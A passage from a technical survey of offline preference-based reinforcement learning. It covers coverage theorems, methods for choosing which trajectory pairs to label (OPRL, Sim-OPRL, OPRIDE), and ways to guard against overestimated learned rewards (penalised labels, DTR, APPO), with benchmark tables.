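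The bound also holds with any other policy in place of $\pi^*$. If that policy is the reference itself, $C$ is zero, so FREEHAND's policy should do at least as well as the recorded behaviour, however few labels there are.

The proof has four steps:

1. With a suitable slack, the true reward is very probably in the confidence set.
2. Every reward in the set predicts the labels about as well as the true one, so its reward differences on the labelled pairs are close to the true differences. The factor $\kappa$ converts closeness in probability into closeness in reward.
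3. The factor $C$ extends this to the comparison between the best policy and the reference, so the best policy's worst-case score is not far below its true score.
4. The chosen policy has the highest worst-case score, and its true score cannot be lower than that.

Choosing a policy by its worst-case value removes one of the three parts of suboptimality described earlier, overestimation along the learned policy's path. This leaves underestimation along the best policy's path, which is limited by how well the data cover that path.

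The theorem assumes that the true reward belongs to the chosen class, that returns are bounded, that labellers follow the specified probability rule, and that the dynamics are known. For unknown dynamics, Zhan and colleagues add a second confidence set, for the transition model, and a second error term. Bounding that term only requires the data to cover single steps.

The analysis also covers labels about single actions, where a person says which of two actions is better in a given state. Here $\kappa$ depends on how much one action can matter, which may stay small even when returns grow with the length of the task. If the best action is always better than the others by a fixed margin, the number of labels needed for a target loss of $\epsilon$ grows as $1/\epsilon$, compared with $1/\epsilon^2$ for trajectory labels. However, the labeller has to judge each action on the assumption that the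 best possible policy takes over afterwards, which is harder than judging a finished clip.

### When recorded steps are not enough

Ordinary offline RL can learn the best policy if the data include every step that policy would take, because it can stitch together steps from different trajectories. Zhan and colleagues prove that this coverage is not enough when labels concern whole trajectories.

Their counterexample needs only one state, two actions (left and right) and two steps. Half of the recorded trajectories go left then right, and the other half go right then left. In one possible world, each left earns 1 and each right earns 0, and in the other the rewards are swapped.

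| Trajectory | In the dataset? | Return if left is good | Return if right is good |
|---|---|---|---|
| left, right | yes | 1 | 1 |
| right, left | yes | 1 | 1 |
| left, left | no | 2 | 0 |
| right, right | no | 0 | 2 |

Both recorded trajectories have a return of 1 in both worlds, so each label is equally likely to favor either trajectory, and more labels would not help to tell the worlds apart. Any policy's losses in the two worlds add up to 2, so it loses at least 1 out of a possible 2 in one of them. If the data included a reward for every step, the problem would be trivial, because each action appears in half of the data at each step.

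A second theorem shows that some dependence on whole-trajectory coverage is unavoidable in general. This is a problem for long tasks, where whole trajectories can be poorly covered even when every single step is well covered. For example, if the behaviour policy picks the right action half the time at each of 20 steps, only about one recorded trajectory in a million gets all of them right.

### When single steps are enough

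A theorem from June 2026 makes the picture less bleak. Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, obtain a guarantee from trajectory preferences that depends only on the coverage of single steps. Leaving out logarithms, a smaller term and errors from imperfect function classes, it is

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) \;\lesssim\; \sqrt{1 + \tfrac{1}{\alpha}}\;\, H^2 \sqrt{\frac{C_{sa}}{n}},$$

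where $n$ is the number of labelled pairs, $H$ the number of steps and $\alpha$ a constant of the comparison model. $C_{sa}$ is the largest ratio between how often the best policy takes an action in a state and how often the data contain it.

The two results are consistent because Ren and Xie assume that one policy produced all the data and that it chose each action based only on the current state and step number. Such a policy could not have produced the data in the counterexample. If the policy goes left half the time at each step, a quarter of its trajectories are left-left and a quarter are right-right, and labels on those are enough to tell which world is real.

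The proof uses an inequality in which this condition does the work. For any function $g$ of state and action,

$$\Big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\sum_h g\Big)^2 \le H\,C_{sa}\;\mathbb{E}_{\text{data}}\Big[\Big(\sum_h g\Big)^2\Big].$$

Let $g$ be the difference between the two candidate rewards, which is 1 for left and −1 for right. A policy that always goes left has a sum of 2, so the left side of the inequality is 4. In the counterexample, $g$ sums to 0 along every recorded trajectory, so the right side is 0 and the inequality fails. If independent coin tosses choose the two actions, the sums are 2, 0, 0 and −2, their average square is 2, and the right side is $2 \times 2 \times 2 = 8$, so the inequality holds. When it holds, two rewards that agree on recorded sums cannot differ much for a policy whose steps are covered.

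Real datasets may violate the condition. For example, a policy that goes left and then right and a policy that goes right and then left each satisfy it, but pooling their data gives exactly the dataset in the counterexample. The medium-replay and medium-expert datasets in D4RL also pool data from different policies. The danger is probably smaller for a walking robot, because its posture reflects much of what it has just done.

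The function classes must also be rich enough. The reward class has to contain the true reward, and the class of value functions has to represent the result of a value update under every candidate reward, at least approximately. Ren and Xie's algorithm, OPAC, then works as follows:

1. Start with a policy that picks actions at random.
2. Search for a reward and a value function together. They should fit the labels and the recorded transitions, but make the current policy look as bad as possible next to the recorded actions.
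3. Make actions with higher values more likely, and go back to step 2.
4. After the last round, keep the policies from all rounds. Each new episode draws one of them at random and follows it to the end.

The reward can thus change in every round, while the two-stage pipeline fixes it before the solver starts.

Whole-trajectory labels still require more data than per-step rewards. Ren and Xie first study labels that give a noisy score for each trajectory, and find that about $H^4 C_{sa}/\epsilon^2$ trajectories are enough for a loss of $\epsilon$. They prove that the $H^4$ is unavoidable. For rewards at every step, the best known lower bound grows with $H^3$, so whole-trajectory labels add one factor of $H$. With 50 steps, a coverage ratio of 2 and a loss of 10% of the highest possible return, the formula gives 500,000 trajectories before constants and logarithms. The bound for preferences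 has the same leading dependence on $H$, apart from $\alpha$. Since $\alpha$ describes how informative comparisons are for returns between 0 and $H$, it may hide growth with $H$ like that of $\kappa$.

All of this assumes that labellers judge a trajectory by the sum of its rewards. Ren and Xie consider a task that succeeds only if every step succeeds. If half the actions at each step are wrong, nearly all recorded trajectories fail, and a failure does not show which step was wrong. Any method then needs on the order of $2^H$ trajectories for a task of $H$ steps, or about a million for 20 steps, even though the data cover each step well.

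### Pairs on which reward models disagree

The theorems of Zhan and colleagues and of Ren and Xie take the labelled pairs as given. In practice, someone has to decide which pairs to show to people, and choosing well can greatly reduce the number of labels needed.

OPRL, the method of Shin and colleagues, selects pairs of clips for labeling when its reward networks disagree about them. If three networks give the left clip a 90%, a 50% and a 10% chance of being preferred, either label will show that at least one of them was badly wrong. If all three give it a 50% chance, the clips are probably about equally good, and a label would add little information.

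With 15 comparisons in the small maze, this rule reached 93.5% of the performance with the true reward, compared with 78.2% for random pairs. In the medium maze, the advantage appeared with AWR but not with CQL, so it is not reliable.

Shin and colleagues' six-person pilot study cannot settle the matter either, because it does not rank the ways to choose pairs. Six successes out of six are also compatible with a true success rate as low as 61%.

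### Simulated and ranked trajectories

OPRL can only show people what the dataset contains. Under that restriction, the counterexample above cannot be solved, and people cannot be shown the stitched path in Tu and colleagues' example because no recording contains it. Sim-OPRL, the method proposed in *Preference Elicitation for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, removes the restriction by learning a model of the environment from the offline data, generating trajectories with the model, and asking people to compare those.

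In the counterexample, the model could simulate left-left and right-right accurately, because it has seen every step in them. Their returns differ by 2, so under the Bradley–Terry model one label would favour the better trajectory with probability 88%, and a few more labels would remove most of the doubt.

Sim-OPRL is pessimistic where the data do not support its model, but optimistic when choosing pairs to label, favoring those whose labels could change which policy seems best. Its guarantee depends on how well the data cover the best policy. The model is the weak point because small errors add up over a long simulated trajectory, and people may judge motions that the real robot could never make. People also need to see the simulated motion, which is easy to show for a maze but harder for a robot with cameras.

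Listwise Reward Estimation, the method that Choi and colleagues tested on their new robot datasets, gets more preference pairs from each answer by keeping a ranked list of segments. To insert a new segment, the labeller compares it with the one in the middle of the list, then with the one in the middle of the half where it belongs, and so on. Each comparison has the usual three answers (better, worse or equal). Sorting 100 segments this way takes at most 573 comparisons and orders all 4,950 possible pairs.

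Choi and colleagues report that ranked lists produce better policies than independent pairs, including when some labels are wrong. Still, 4,950 ordered pairs derived from 573 answers are less useful than 4,950 separate answers. If the first comparison for a new segment is wrong, the segment goes in the wrong half of the list, and the reward model may then train on dozens of wrong pairs.

### Pairs on which value estimates disagree

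Reward disagreement can waste labels on behaviour that no good policy would show. *OPRIDE* therefore proposes asking about pairs that matter for the value of behaviour. The method trains several reward networks on the labels so far, and then trains a value function for each of them with an offline solver. It looks for the two trajectories and two value functions that maximise

$$\Big|\big(V_i(\tau_1) - V_j(\tau_1)\big) - \big(V_i(\tau_2) - V_j(\tau_2)\big)\Big|.$$

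Suppose one value function gives two trajectories 10 and 4, and another gives them 3 and 9. The expression equals $|7 - (-5)| = 12$, and a label would help decide which function is right. If the values are instead 20 and 15 under one function and 12 and 7 under the other, the expression is zero. The functions disagree by 8 on each trajectory but agree that the gap between the trajectories is 5, and a comparison can test only that gap.

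This takes more computation than OPRL, because the value functions need updating after every answer. To reduce this computation, the reward networks share all layers except the last and train on a sample of segments.

The experiments use ten labels per task, segments of 50 steps and IQL as the solver for every method. On ten robot-arm tasks from Meta-World, OPRIDE's normalised scores average 67.3 (the paper prints 65.3, which does not match its own rows). OPRL with reward disagreement averages about 30 and Preference Transformer 31. Information Directed Reward Learning (Lindner et al., 2021), which also selects labels that help identify the best policy, comes closest at 57. On six AntMaze tasks, OPRIDE leads that method by only four points, 56.8 to 52.8.

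An older method with the same aim as OPRIDE achieves most of OPRIDE's improvement over OPRL on the robot arm. This is stronger evidence for choosing queries to learn about the policy than for OPRIDE's particular formula.

The paper also trained the solver on a reward of zero everywhere. Four tasks appear in both sets of results:

| Task | Zero reward | OPRL | Preference Transformer | Information Directed Reward Learning | OPRIDE |
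|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| push | 57.5 | 10.6 | 16.7 | 30.7 | 59.1 |
| push-wall | 81.9 | 7.4 | 74.8 | 89.2 | 102.2 |
| soccer | 33.3 | 34.3 | 51.3 | 44.3 | 45.4 |
| sweep | 29.0 | 6.8 | 8.0 | 73.0 | 78.5 |

On three of the four tasks, a policy trained without any reward beat both OPRL and Preference Transformer, which were trained with ten badly chosen labels. Even OPRIDE's lead over the no-reward policy was smaller than the variation between runs on the push task, though it was almost 50 points on the sweeping task.

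Random pairs do so badly partly because only 5% of the data come from a noisy version of a script that performs the task. If segments are drawn in proportion to each part's share of the data, ten random pairs include none of these segments 36% of the time, so the labels are only comparisons between irrelevant behaviours. The choice of pairs should matter less in a dataset where most of the behaviour is relevant.

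### A shorter horizon where estimates vary

OPRIDE's other component applies after the labelling, when the solver trains the final policy. For each transition, it measures how much the Q-functions from the different reward models vary. The $m$ per cent of transitions with the highest variance in each batch get a smaller discount factor than usual in their training target. Values between 0.7 and 0.8 worked best for this smaller factor, though the results did not depend much on it.

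If the next state has an estimated value of 50, it adds 49.5 to the target with a discount factor of 0.99 and 35 with a factor of 0.7. The lower factor therefore makes an uncertain transition look less attractive, and an error in a distant reward affects earlier decisions less.

Using a smaller factor for uncertain transitions is pessimistic only if values are positive. If the estimated value is −50, lowering the factor from 0.99 to 0.7 raises the contribution from −49.5 to −35 and makes the uncertain transition look better. The paper assumes rewards between 0 and 1, which prevents this, but comparisons of equal-length segments do not determine the sign of the learned rewards. Anyone who uses the rule has to make sure that the reward model cannot output negative numbers.

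An ablation on seven Meta-World tasks separates the two components in part. The averages below are computed from the paper's scores for each task.

| Choice of pairs | Discount | Average, all seven | Peg insertion | Sweep | Average, other five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| random (Preference Transformer) | ordinary | 45.8 | 16.8 | 8.0 | 59.1 |
| random | reduced | 58.1 | 13.8 | 28.7 | 72.8 |
| reward disagreement | reduced | 56.8 | 9.7 | 18.2 | 73.9 |
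| value disagreement | reduced | 83.5 | 79.0 | 78.5 | 85.4 |

Reducing the discount adds about 12 points with random pairs, and choosing pairs by value adds another 25. Two tasks, peg insertion and sweeping, account for almost two thirds of the 25-point gain. On the other five tasks, the two changes help about equally. Choosing pairs by reward disagreement does no better than choosing them at random, in contrast to Shin and colleagues' result in the small maze.

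This comparison omits value-based pairs with an ordinary discount. Testing that combination would show whether well-chosen labels make the reduced discount unnecessary. That is plausible, because better labels should leave less overestimation to correct.

### The bound on query selection

The paper also proves a bound for choosing queries by disagreement about value:

$$\text{suboptimality} \;\lesssim\; \sqrt{\frac{C^\dagger \log(N|\mathcal Q||\Pi|)}{N(1-\gamma)^2}} \;+\; \sqrt{\frac{\kappa\, d\, \log(K|\Delta\mathcal R|)}{K(1-\gamma)}}.$$

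The first term is the error from the offline data. It shrinks with the dataset size $N$ and grows with a coverage coefficient $C^\dagger$ and the number of candidate value functions and policies. The second term is the error from the preferences, where $K$ is the number of labels and $|\Delta\mathcal R|$ is the number of candidate reward differences. The Eluder dimension $d$ is roughly the length of the longest sequence of comparisons in which no answer is determined by the earlier ones.

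With a million data points, ten labels and a discount factor of 0.99, the parts of the two terms that depend on these numbers are 0.1 and 3.2. Labels are therefore the bottleneck, and recording more behaviour would hardly help. According to the paper, the preference error is smaller than in purely online learning by a factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$, because the offline data already contain information about the dynamics.

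### Where theory and practice part

The bound is for a different algorithm from the one that produced the scores. The analysed procedure keeps a confidence set of return functions and a set of policies that could still be the best. It picks the two policies whose values the candidate return functions disagree about most, samples a trajectory from each and has the two compared. Sampling from a policy requires the environment or a model of it. The tested version searches recorded trajectories instead, replaces the confidence set with a few networks, and doesn't check whether either trajectory could come from a good policy. The bound also leaves out the discount reduction.

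FREEHAND's worst-case search is also computationally hard in general, as Zhan and colleagues point out. They suggest a practical version that alternates between improving the policy and making the reward less favourable to it, with a penalty for rewards that fit the labels badly. They expect this to work because a related method succeeded in ordinary offline RL. But every update requires fresh trajectories from the current policy, so a user with only a dataset would have to train a dynamics model first. OPAC avoids simulated trajectories, but each round requires finding the best combination of reward and value function among all candidates, which nobody can guarantee for neural networks.

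The guarantees also require far more labels than experiments have used. For segments of 50 steps with rewards of up to 1 per step, $\kappa$ is about $5 \times 10^{21}$, and FREEHAND's guarantee requires a number of labels proportional to $\kappa^2$. OPRIDE produced useful policies from ten labels. The bounds cover the worst reward in the class and the worst distribution of data, while in a benchmark task most of the plausible rewards may lead to much the same policy. A user therefore cannot work out from the theorems how many labels to collect. Trial runs on a similar simulated task are a better guide, if they include a run with zero reward.

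The theory is more useful for deciding which trajectories to compare. Comparing two mediocre recorded trajectories gives little information about a policy that would behave like neither, and in the left-right example no number of such comparisons would help. OPRIDE and Sim-OPRL therefore both try to collect labels that affect the choice of policy.

Worst-case choice has had less influence. After collecting the last label, OPRIDE averages its reward networks and trains IQL on the result. If four networks give a transition a reward of 0.2 and a fifth gives it 1.0, IQL receives 0.36, whereas the least favourable network alone would give 0.2.

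## How can the pipeline be protected against overestimated rewards?

Pessimism in an offline reinforcement learning algorithm guards against actions that are rare in the dataset, but not against overestimated rewards. Researchers have tried three remedies: lowering the learned reward where several reward models disagree, limiting how freely the algorithm combines parts of different trajectories, and training the policy against an unfavourable reward. All three have raised average scores in simulation, although some of the largest gains come from datasets on which a policy can do well without any reward.

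### Penalising disagreement

Take the earlier example in which four reward networks give a transition 0.2 and a fifth gives it 1.0, for an average of 0.36. The standard deviation is 0.32, so subtracting one standard deviation leaves a reward of 0.04. If all five networks had given 0.36, the reward would have stayed at 0.36. With $\bar r$ for the average, $u$ for the standard deviation and $k$ for the strength of the penalty, the label is

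$$\hat r(s,a) = \max\big\{\bar r(s,a) - k\,u(s,a),\; 0\big\}.$$

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes the same subtraction for methods that learn a model of the environment, where $u$ measures uncertainty about the dynamics instead of the reward. The penalty only reduces overestimates on which the networks disagree. If misleading labels led all five networks to overrate the same stride, the standard deviation would be close to zero and the stride would keep its high reward.

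Hu, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *The Provable Benefits of Unsupervised Data Sharing for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, analysed this penalty for a small dataset with true rewards and a larger one without any. Their theory assumes that rewards and transition probabilities are linear in $d$ known features $\phi(s,a)$. They fit the reward by regression and subtract

$$\alpha\sqrt{\phi^\top \Lambda^{-1}\phi}, \qquad \Lambda = I + \sum_{\text{labelled}} \phi\,\phi^\top.$$

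If every state-action pair has its own feature, the square root is $1/\sqrt{1+n}$, where $n$ is the number of labels for that pair. The penalty is then $\alpha$ for a pair without labels, $\alpha/2$ after 3 labels and $\alpha/10$ after 99. Unlabelled transitions don't appear in $\Lambda$, so adding more of them does not make the reward more certain.

With a pessimistic solver, the resulting policy satisfies, with high probability,

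$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) \le \frac{2c\,r_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\frac{d^3\zeta_1}{N_0C_0 + N_1C_1}} + \frac{4\,r_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{d^2\zeta_2}{N_0C_0}}.$$

$N_0$ and $N_1$ are the numbers of labelled and unlabelled transitions, and $C_0$ and $C_1$ measure how well each set covers the best policy (higher is better here). $c$ is a constant, and $\zeta_1$ and $\zeta_2$ are logarithmic factors. Adding 950,000 unlabelled transitions to 50,000 labelled ones with equal coverage cuts the first term to about 22% of its size and leaves the second unchanged.

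Setting $k$ to zero gives plain reward prediction. A very large $k$ sets every uncertain reward to zero, which is how Yu, Kumar and colleagues filled in missing rewards. Intermediate values of the penalty fall between these two methods.

### Results with penalised labels

In their experiments, Hu and colleagues trained ten reward networks and used IQL as the solver. They took the lowest of the ten predictions, which is on average about 1.5 standard deviations below the mean, and subtracted another $k$ standard deviations. They set $k$ to 25 times the relative drop in average reward from the labelled to the unlabelled data. If the labelled data average 1.0 and the predictions for the unlabelled data average 0.9, $k$ is 2.5. If the unlabelled data have the higher average, $k$ is zero.

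The AntMaze results are the most informative, because the robot has to reach a particular goal. Hu and colleagues assigned each recorded trajectory to one of three goals, either the one nearest its end or a random one, and kept the rewards only for the goal being trained. The table shows normalised scores.

| Dataset and assignment | Zero labels | Plain prediction | Penalised labels | Zero labels, selected data |
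|---|---|---|---|---|
| play, nearest goal | 15.8 | 26.2 | 40.0 | 40.6 |
| play, random | 19.6 | 27.2 | 29.2 | 37.2 |
| diverse, nearest goal | 8.7 | 20.2 | 53.2 | 33.3 |
| diverse, random | 9.7 | 42.2 | 42.5 | 40.7 |

The penalty adds 14 and 33 points where the labelled and unlabelled trajectories lead to different places, and almost nothing where they are alike. This is expected, since reward networks should make larger errors on unfamiliar behaviour. The last column gives unlabelled transitions a reward of zero and selects which ones to share by their estimated value. This simpler method does clearly worse than the penalised labels on only one of the four datasets.

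On Meta-World, the penalty raised the average score over four robot-arm tasks from 105.5 to 119.1, but nearly all of the gain came from the drawer-opening task. Training with all reward labels set to zero gave an average of 57.2, so the reward does matter in this experiment.

The results for Hopper and Walker2d are harder to interpret. Hu and colleagues combined 50,000 labelled transitions from one kind of policy with 100,000 unlabelled ones from another.

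| Labelled and unlabelled data | Zero labels | Plain prediction | Penalised labels | True rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, expert and random | 53.3 | 27.9 | 42.7 | 18.1 |
| Hopper, random and expert | 4.3 | 84.7 | 92.3 | 40.1 |
| Walker2d, expert and random | 25.7 | 2.7 | 39.5 | 22.6 |
| Walker2d, random and expert | 0.4 | 95.3 | 101.4 | 15.8 |

Penalised labels scored higher than plain predictions in every row. But in the last row, IQL scored 95.3 with predicted rewards and 15.8 with the true ones, so these scores must depend on something besides the accuracy of the reward. The paper's appendix gives different scores for the penalised labels in the same settings, such as 77.6 instead of 39.5 for Walker2d with expert labels. In that setting, ten networks without a penalty scored 18.9, so the penalty's benefit is about 21 or 59 points, depending on which score is used. A single network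 without a penalty scored 39.6 when its training stopped after two passes through the data.

### Penalties on preference-learned rewards

Hu and colleagues used true rewards as labels. Preference labels leave each reward network's additive constant undetermined, so part of the disagreement between networks can be meaningless. If the rewards of two networks differ only by a constant 0.5, their standard deviation is 0.25 at every transition. A penalty based on this standard deviation would lower every reward for no reason, and the cut-off at zero could erase real differences among the lower rewards. Subtracting each network's average over the dataset before measuring the disagreement avoids this.

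The cut-off assumes that no true reward is below zero. For a tanh network, either the cut-off would have to be −1 or the rewards would first have to be shifted to a non-negative range.

*LEASE* (2024) uses uncertainty to filter preference labels rather than to adjust the rewards. It generates new trajectory pairs with a learned model of the environment, labels them with the current reward model, and keeps only pairs for which the predicted preference is confident and varies little between reward models. The paper reports performance comparable to its baseline with fewer human labels. A mistake that all the reward models share can still pass the filter, and training on it would make the models more confident in it.

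### Too much pessimism?

The solver may already penalise the behaviour whose reward has just been lowered, because an action that is rare in the whole dataset is usually rare in the labelled part too. In the earlier CQL example, the solver raises the value of the common action A by 0.04 and lowers the value of the rare action B by 0.40. Suppose A is truly worth 0.5 and B 1.0, and the reward model is right about both. Its networks give different estimates for B, however, so a reward penalty subtracts 0.1 from B's reward.

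| | Value of A | Value of B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward penalty only | 0.50 | 0.90 | B |
| CQL's penalty only | 0.54 | 0.60 | B |
| Both | 0.54 | 0.50 | A |

Either penalty alone leaves the better action first, but together they reverse the order.

In theory, the solver's penalty covers errors from limited transitions, and the reward penalty covers errors from limited labels. *Uncertainty-Guided Reward Labeling for Reinforcement Learning under Limited Feedback* (2026) combines Hu and colleagues' penalised rewards with a pessimistic solver whose error bound does not depend on which transitions have labels. The paper therefore studies which transitions to label so that the reward model improves the policy most. Collecting those labels shrinks the reward penalty by reducing uncertainty, whereas lowering $k$ shrinks the penalty but leaves the uncertainty unchanged.

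The measurements so far are limited. Hu and colleagues varied only $k$ and used only IQL, on Hopper and Walker2d. They found that intermediate values gave a better trade-off than either plain prediction or zero labels, so too much reward pessimism can hurt. Unlike IQL, CQL also subtracts from the values of rare actions, so its best $k$ could well be smaller.

### Keeping close to whole trajectories

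Tu and colleagues' method, In-Dataset Trajectory Return Regularization (DTR), targets stitched paths made of overrated steps. It starts from Decision Transformer, which imitates whole trajectories with high returns, and gradually adds the influence of a Q-function:

1. Train three per-step reward networks on the preference labels. Normalise each network's rewards separately, average them, and relabel the dataset.
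2. Train a Decision Transformer to predict the recorded actions and states, given the learned return-to-go.
3. At the same time, train a Q-function. Its target adds up the learned rewards along a recorded stretch of up to 20 steps, then adds the value of the policy's own action at the end of the stretch.
4. Train the policy to choose actions with high Q-values as well, and increase the weight of this goal as training proceeds.

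The policy's loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_\pi = \mathcal{L}_{\text{imitation}} - \frac{\eta}{\text{mean}\,|Q|}\sum Q(s,\pi(s)), \qquad \eta = \eta_{\max}\times\text{share of training completed}.$$

For example, with $\eta_{\max} = 2$, $\eta$ is 0 at the start of training and 1 halfway through, whereas TD3+BC keeps its coefficient at 2.5 throughout. Tu and colleagues want the policy to imitate good trajectories first, so that later stitching happens close to them.

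When the policy runs, it receives five target returns, from half to twice the highest learned return in the dataset. Each target produces one action, and the program carries out the one with the highest Q-value. The target then falls by a fixed amount per step, so the reward model needn't run alongside the policy. Choosing the highest of five estimates again favours overestimated actions, but much less than taking the maximum over all actions would.

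### Normalising each network separately

If rewards are normalised after averaging, the network with the widest range of outputs mostly determines how the average varies. This happens, for example, when one network's rewards range from 0 to 1 over the dataset and the other two networks' rewards range only from 0.50 to 0.52.

| | Network 1 | Network 2 | Network 3 | Plain average | Average after normalising each |
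|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transition X | 0.2 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.41 | 0.73 |
| Transition Y | 0.8 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.27 |

Two of the three networks rank X higher, but the plain average favours Y. Rescaling each network's outputs to run from 0 to 1 before averaging gives all three equal influence. A wide range doesn't indicate that a network is more reliable, because preference labels barely determine the scale of a reward model.

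DTR uses per-step networks because transformer reward models did worse in tests by Tu and colleagues, who had trained the transformer on 200-step segments. When it labelled a 712-step Hopper run, its rewards repeated every 200 steps and hardly reflected the jumps and landings.

### How much DTR improves the policy

The table shows average normalised scores on the nine datasets for HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2d.

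| Method | Average | Origin of the score |
|---|---|---|
| TD3+BC | 51.9 | copied from Yuan and colleagues |
| Decision Transformer | 67.5 | Tu and colleagues' runs |
| IQL | 73.3 | copied from Yuan and colleagues |
| Flow to Better | 77.4 | copied from its own paper |
| Q-value Regularized Transformer | 78.3 | Tu and colleagues' runs |
| DTR | 82.9 | Tu and colleagues' runs |

Flow to Better, the best earlier preference-based method in the comparison, uses a diffusion model to generate improved trajectories. Its paper came out in 2023, before Yuan and colleagues published the labels that DTR uses, so its score and DTR's probably come from training on different labels. DTR's lead over IQL is better supported, because Pang and colleagues later ran both methods themselves and found a gap of about nine points.

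Decision Transformer alone scored below IQL, so avoiding stitching altogether does not solve the problem. Combining it with a Q-function at a constant weight, as the Q-value Regularized Transformer does, gave an average score of 78.3, 5 points above IQL. Adding only the growing coefficient raised the average to 80.3, and adding only ensemble normalisation raised it to 79.6. DTR uses both and averaged 82.9, 9.6 points above IQL.

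Nearly half of DTR's gain over IQL comes from the Hopper medium dataset, where the score rose from 50.8 to 90.7. Li and colleagues' zero-reward ATAC policy scored 94.0 on the same dataset. DTR's improvement there may therefore come from keeping the robot upright, which would make it weak evidence that DTR handles reward errors well. On HalfCheetah, where staying upright cannot explain a high score, DTR's average gain over IQL is only 1.3 points.

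DTR averaged 49.1 on six robot-hand datasets, compared with 38.1 for IQL and 41.3 for Decision Transformer. On these datasets it used very small values of $\eta_{\max}$, between 0.001 and 0.1, so the Q-function hardly influenced the policy's training. Much of DTR's effect probably came from choosing among the five candidate actions. Tu and colleagues tuned $\eta_{\max}$ separately for different tasks and datasets using true scores, which a user without a simulator could not do.

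DTR also takes twice as long to train as IQL, with about two minutes to fit the reward networks and about ten hours to train the policy. Flow to Better takes 36 hours.

The method also depends on unlabelled data. Using only the trajectories in the labelled pairs lowered the average score from 82.9 to 73.4, and the Hopper medium-replay score from 92.5 to 49.0. The labelled pairs already contain up to 800,000 transitions, counting repeats, so a smaller labelled set might cause a larger drop. Hu and colleagues' bound also predicts a benefit from unlabelled transitions, but for a method with penalised rewards. Tu and colleagues prove a similar bound for a policy chosen under the least favourable reward in a confidence set, but they acknowledge that DTR does not choose its policy this way.

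### Why normalisation helps some rewards and harms others

Ensemble normalisation also works with other solvers. It raised TD3+BC's average from 51.9 to 64.1 but IQL's only from 73.3 to 74.2. The starting scores are the copied ones, so a one-point difference means little. The contrast makes sense because IQL already rescales its rewards and TD3+BC is sensitive to a constant added to them.

With the true reward, the same normalisation clearly lowered the scores. Tu and colleagues suggest that normalising precise rewards makes value estimates inaccurate. But rescaling and shifting a reward loses no information, so the cause is more likely to be how the solver responds to the new scale and constant. On Hopper and Walker2d, a downward shift can remove the true reward's bonus for staying upright, while a learned reward has no carefully chosen constant to lose. Repeating the test on HalfCheetah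 alone would rule out the effect of episodes ending early.

### Training the reward against the policy

FREEHAND's worst-case search over a confidence set of rewards is impractical with neural networks. Kang and Oh (2025), in *Adversarial Policy Optimization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, replace the set with a penalty. Their method, APPO, alternates between improving the policy and finding a reward that makes it look bad:

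$$\min_r\; J_r(\pi) - J_r(\pi_\beta) + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\,\Big|\big(r(\tau^0) - r(\tau^1)\big) - \big(\hat r(\tau^0) - \hat r(\tau^1)\big)\Big|.$$

The first two terms measure how much better the policy does than the behaviour policy $\pi_\beta$ under reward $r$. The last term averages over pairs of recorded trajectories and penalises $r$ for departing from the fitted reward $\hat r$. It uses only the difference in reward between the two trajectories in a pair, so adding a constant to $r$ has no effect on this term when the trajectories have equal length.

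In a one-step task, suppose that action B makes up 10% of the data, the current policy always chooses B, and $\lambda$ is 2. Lowering B's reward by 0.1 cuts the policy's lead by 0.09. It also changes the difference in 18% of random pairs, which adds a penalty of $2 \times 0.018 = 0.036$. Because the penalty is smaller than the cut, the minimisation lowers B's reward. If B made up half the data, the same change would cut the lead by 0.05 and add a penalty of 0.1, so B's reward would stay the same. At this $\lambda$, the minimisation lowers the rewards only of actions that make up less than a quarter of the data.

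Rarity here is measured across all recorded trajectories, not just the labelled ones, so a common stride that no label covers would keep its overestimated reward. In the proof, labelled and unlabelled trajectories come from the same policy, so what is common in one set is also common in the other. With few labels, this match may not hold.

APPO doesn't need a second reward network because a Q-function already implies a reward, $Q(s,a) - \gamma V(s')$. It trains the Q-function directly, using a loss with two terms. The first has the same form as CQL's penalty, lowering the values of the policy's actions and raising those of the recorded actions. The second compares the implied and learned rewards, summed over 25-step segments. CQL fits the learned reward at every step, while APPO fits only the differences between segment totals, which are closer to what the preference labels measure.

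Kang and Oh prove that halving their method's target loss takes four times as many labels and sixteen times as many unlabelled trajectories. FREEHAND needs four times as many of each. The guarantee also requires good coverage of whole trajectories, and it applies to a version that uses a learned transition model. The tested program uses the recorded next states instead.

They tested APPO on Choi and colleagues' Meta-World medium-replay data, which they chose because policies cannot learn these tasks from random or constant rewards. A program labelled the pairs by comparing true rewards. The table shows percentage success rates with 500 labels, averaged over five seeds. APPO and IQL with the learned reward use the same kind of reward model.

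| Task | IQL, true reward | IQL, learned reward | APPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Press a button from above | 88 | 10 | 54 |
| Press a button behind a wall | 56 | 0.3 | 64 |
| Turn a dial | 75 | 61 | 81 |
| Close a box | 93 | 29 | 18 |
| Sweep | 98 | 87 | 27 |
| Sweep an object into a hole | 79 | 28 | 24 |
| Open a drawer | 100 | 98 | 88 |
| Pull a lever | 98 | 79 | 76 |
| Average | 86 | 49 | 54 |

APPO leads by only five points on average, doing much worse on sweeping and much better on the two button tasks. With 1,000 labels, the lead was again about five points. The baseline is also uncertain, because Choi and colleagues had reported much lower scores for IQL with a learned reward, at 51% on the lever task compared with 79% here, and 10% on the box task compared with 29% here.

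On the task with a button behind a wall, IQL almost never succeeded with the learned reward, while APPO did slightly better than IQL trained on the true reward. The learned reward must therefore have contained enough information for the task, and IQL failed to use it.

APPO took three to four hours to train. It has only one algorithm-specific setting, the balance between the two terms, while IQL has at least two. APPO worked with a wide range of values for that setting.

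None of the experiments by Hu, Tu or Kang and their colleagues used CQL as the solver. A useful test would be to relabel the Hopper medium-replay data, on which CQL collapsed, with penalised and non-negative rewards, and train CQL on it. Repeating the run with the same non-negative shift but no penalty would show whether the penalty itself helped.

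## Is it better to do without the reward model?

In 2023, researchers proposed four methods that train a policy on preference labels without first fitting a reward model. In their original papers, they mostly matched or beat the two-stage pipeline, which fits a reward model and then runs offline reinforcement learning. But the pipeline's score on the same labels varies so much between research groups that few of these wins can be credited to dropping the reward model. Three of the methods also drop the value function, which may matter more than dropping the reward model.

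### The case against a reward model

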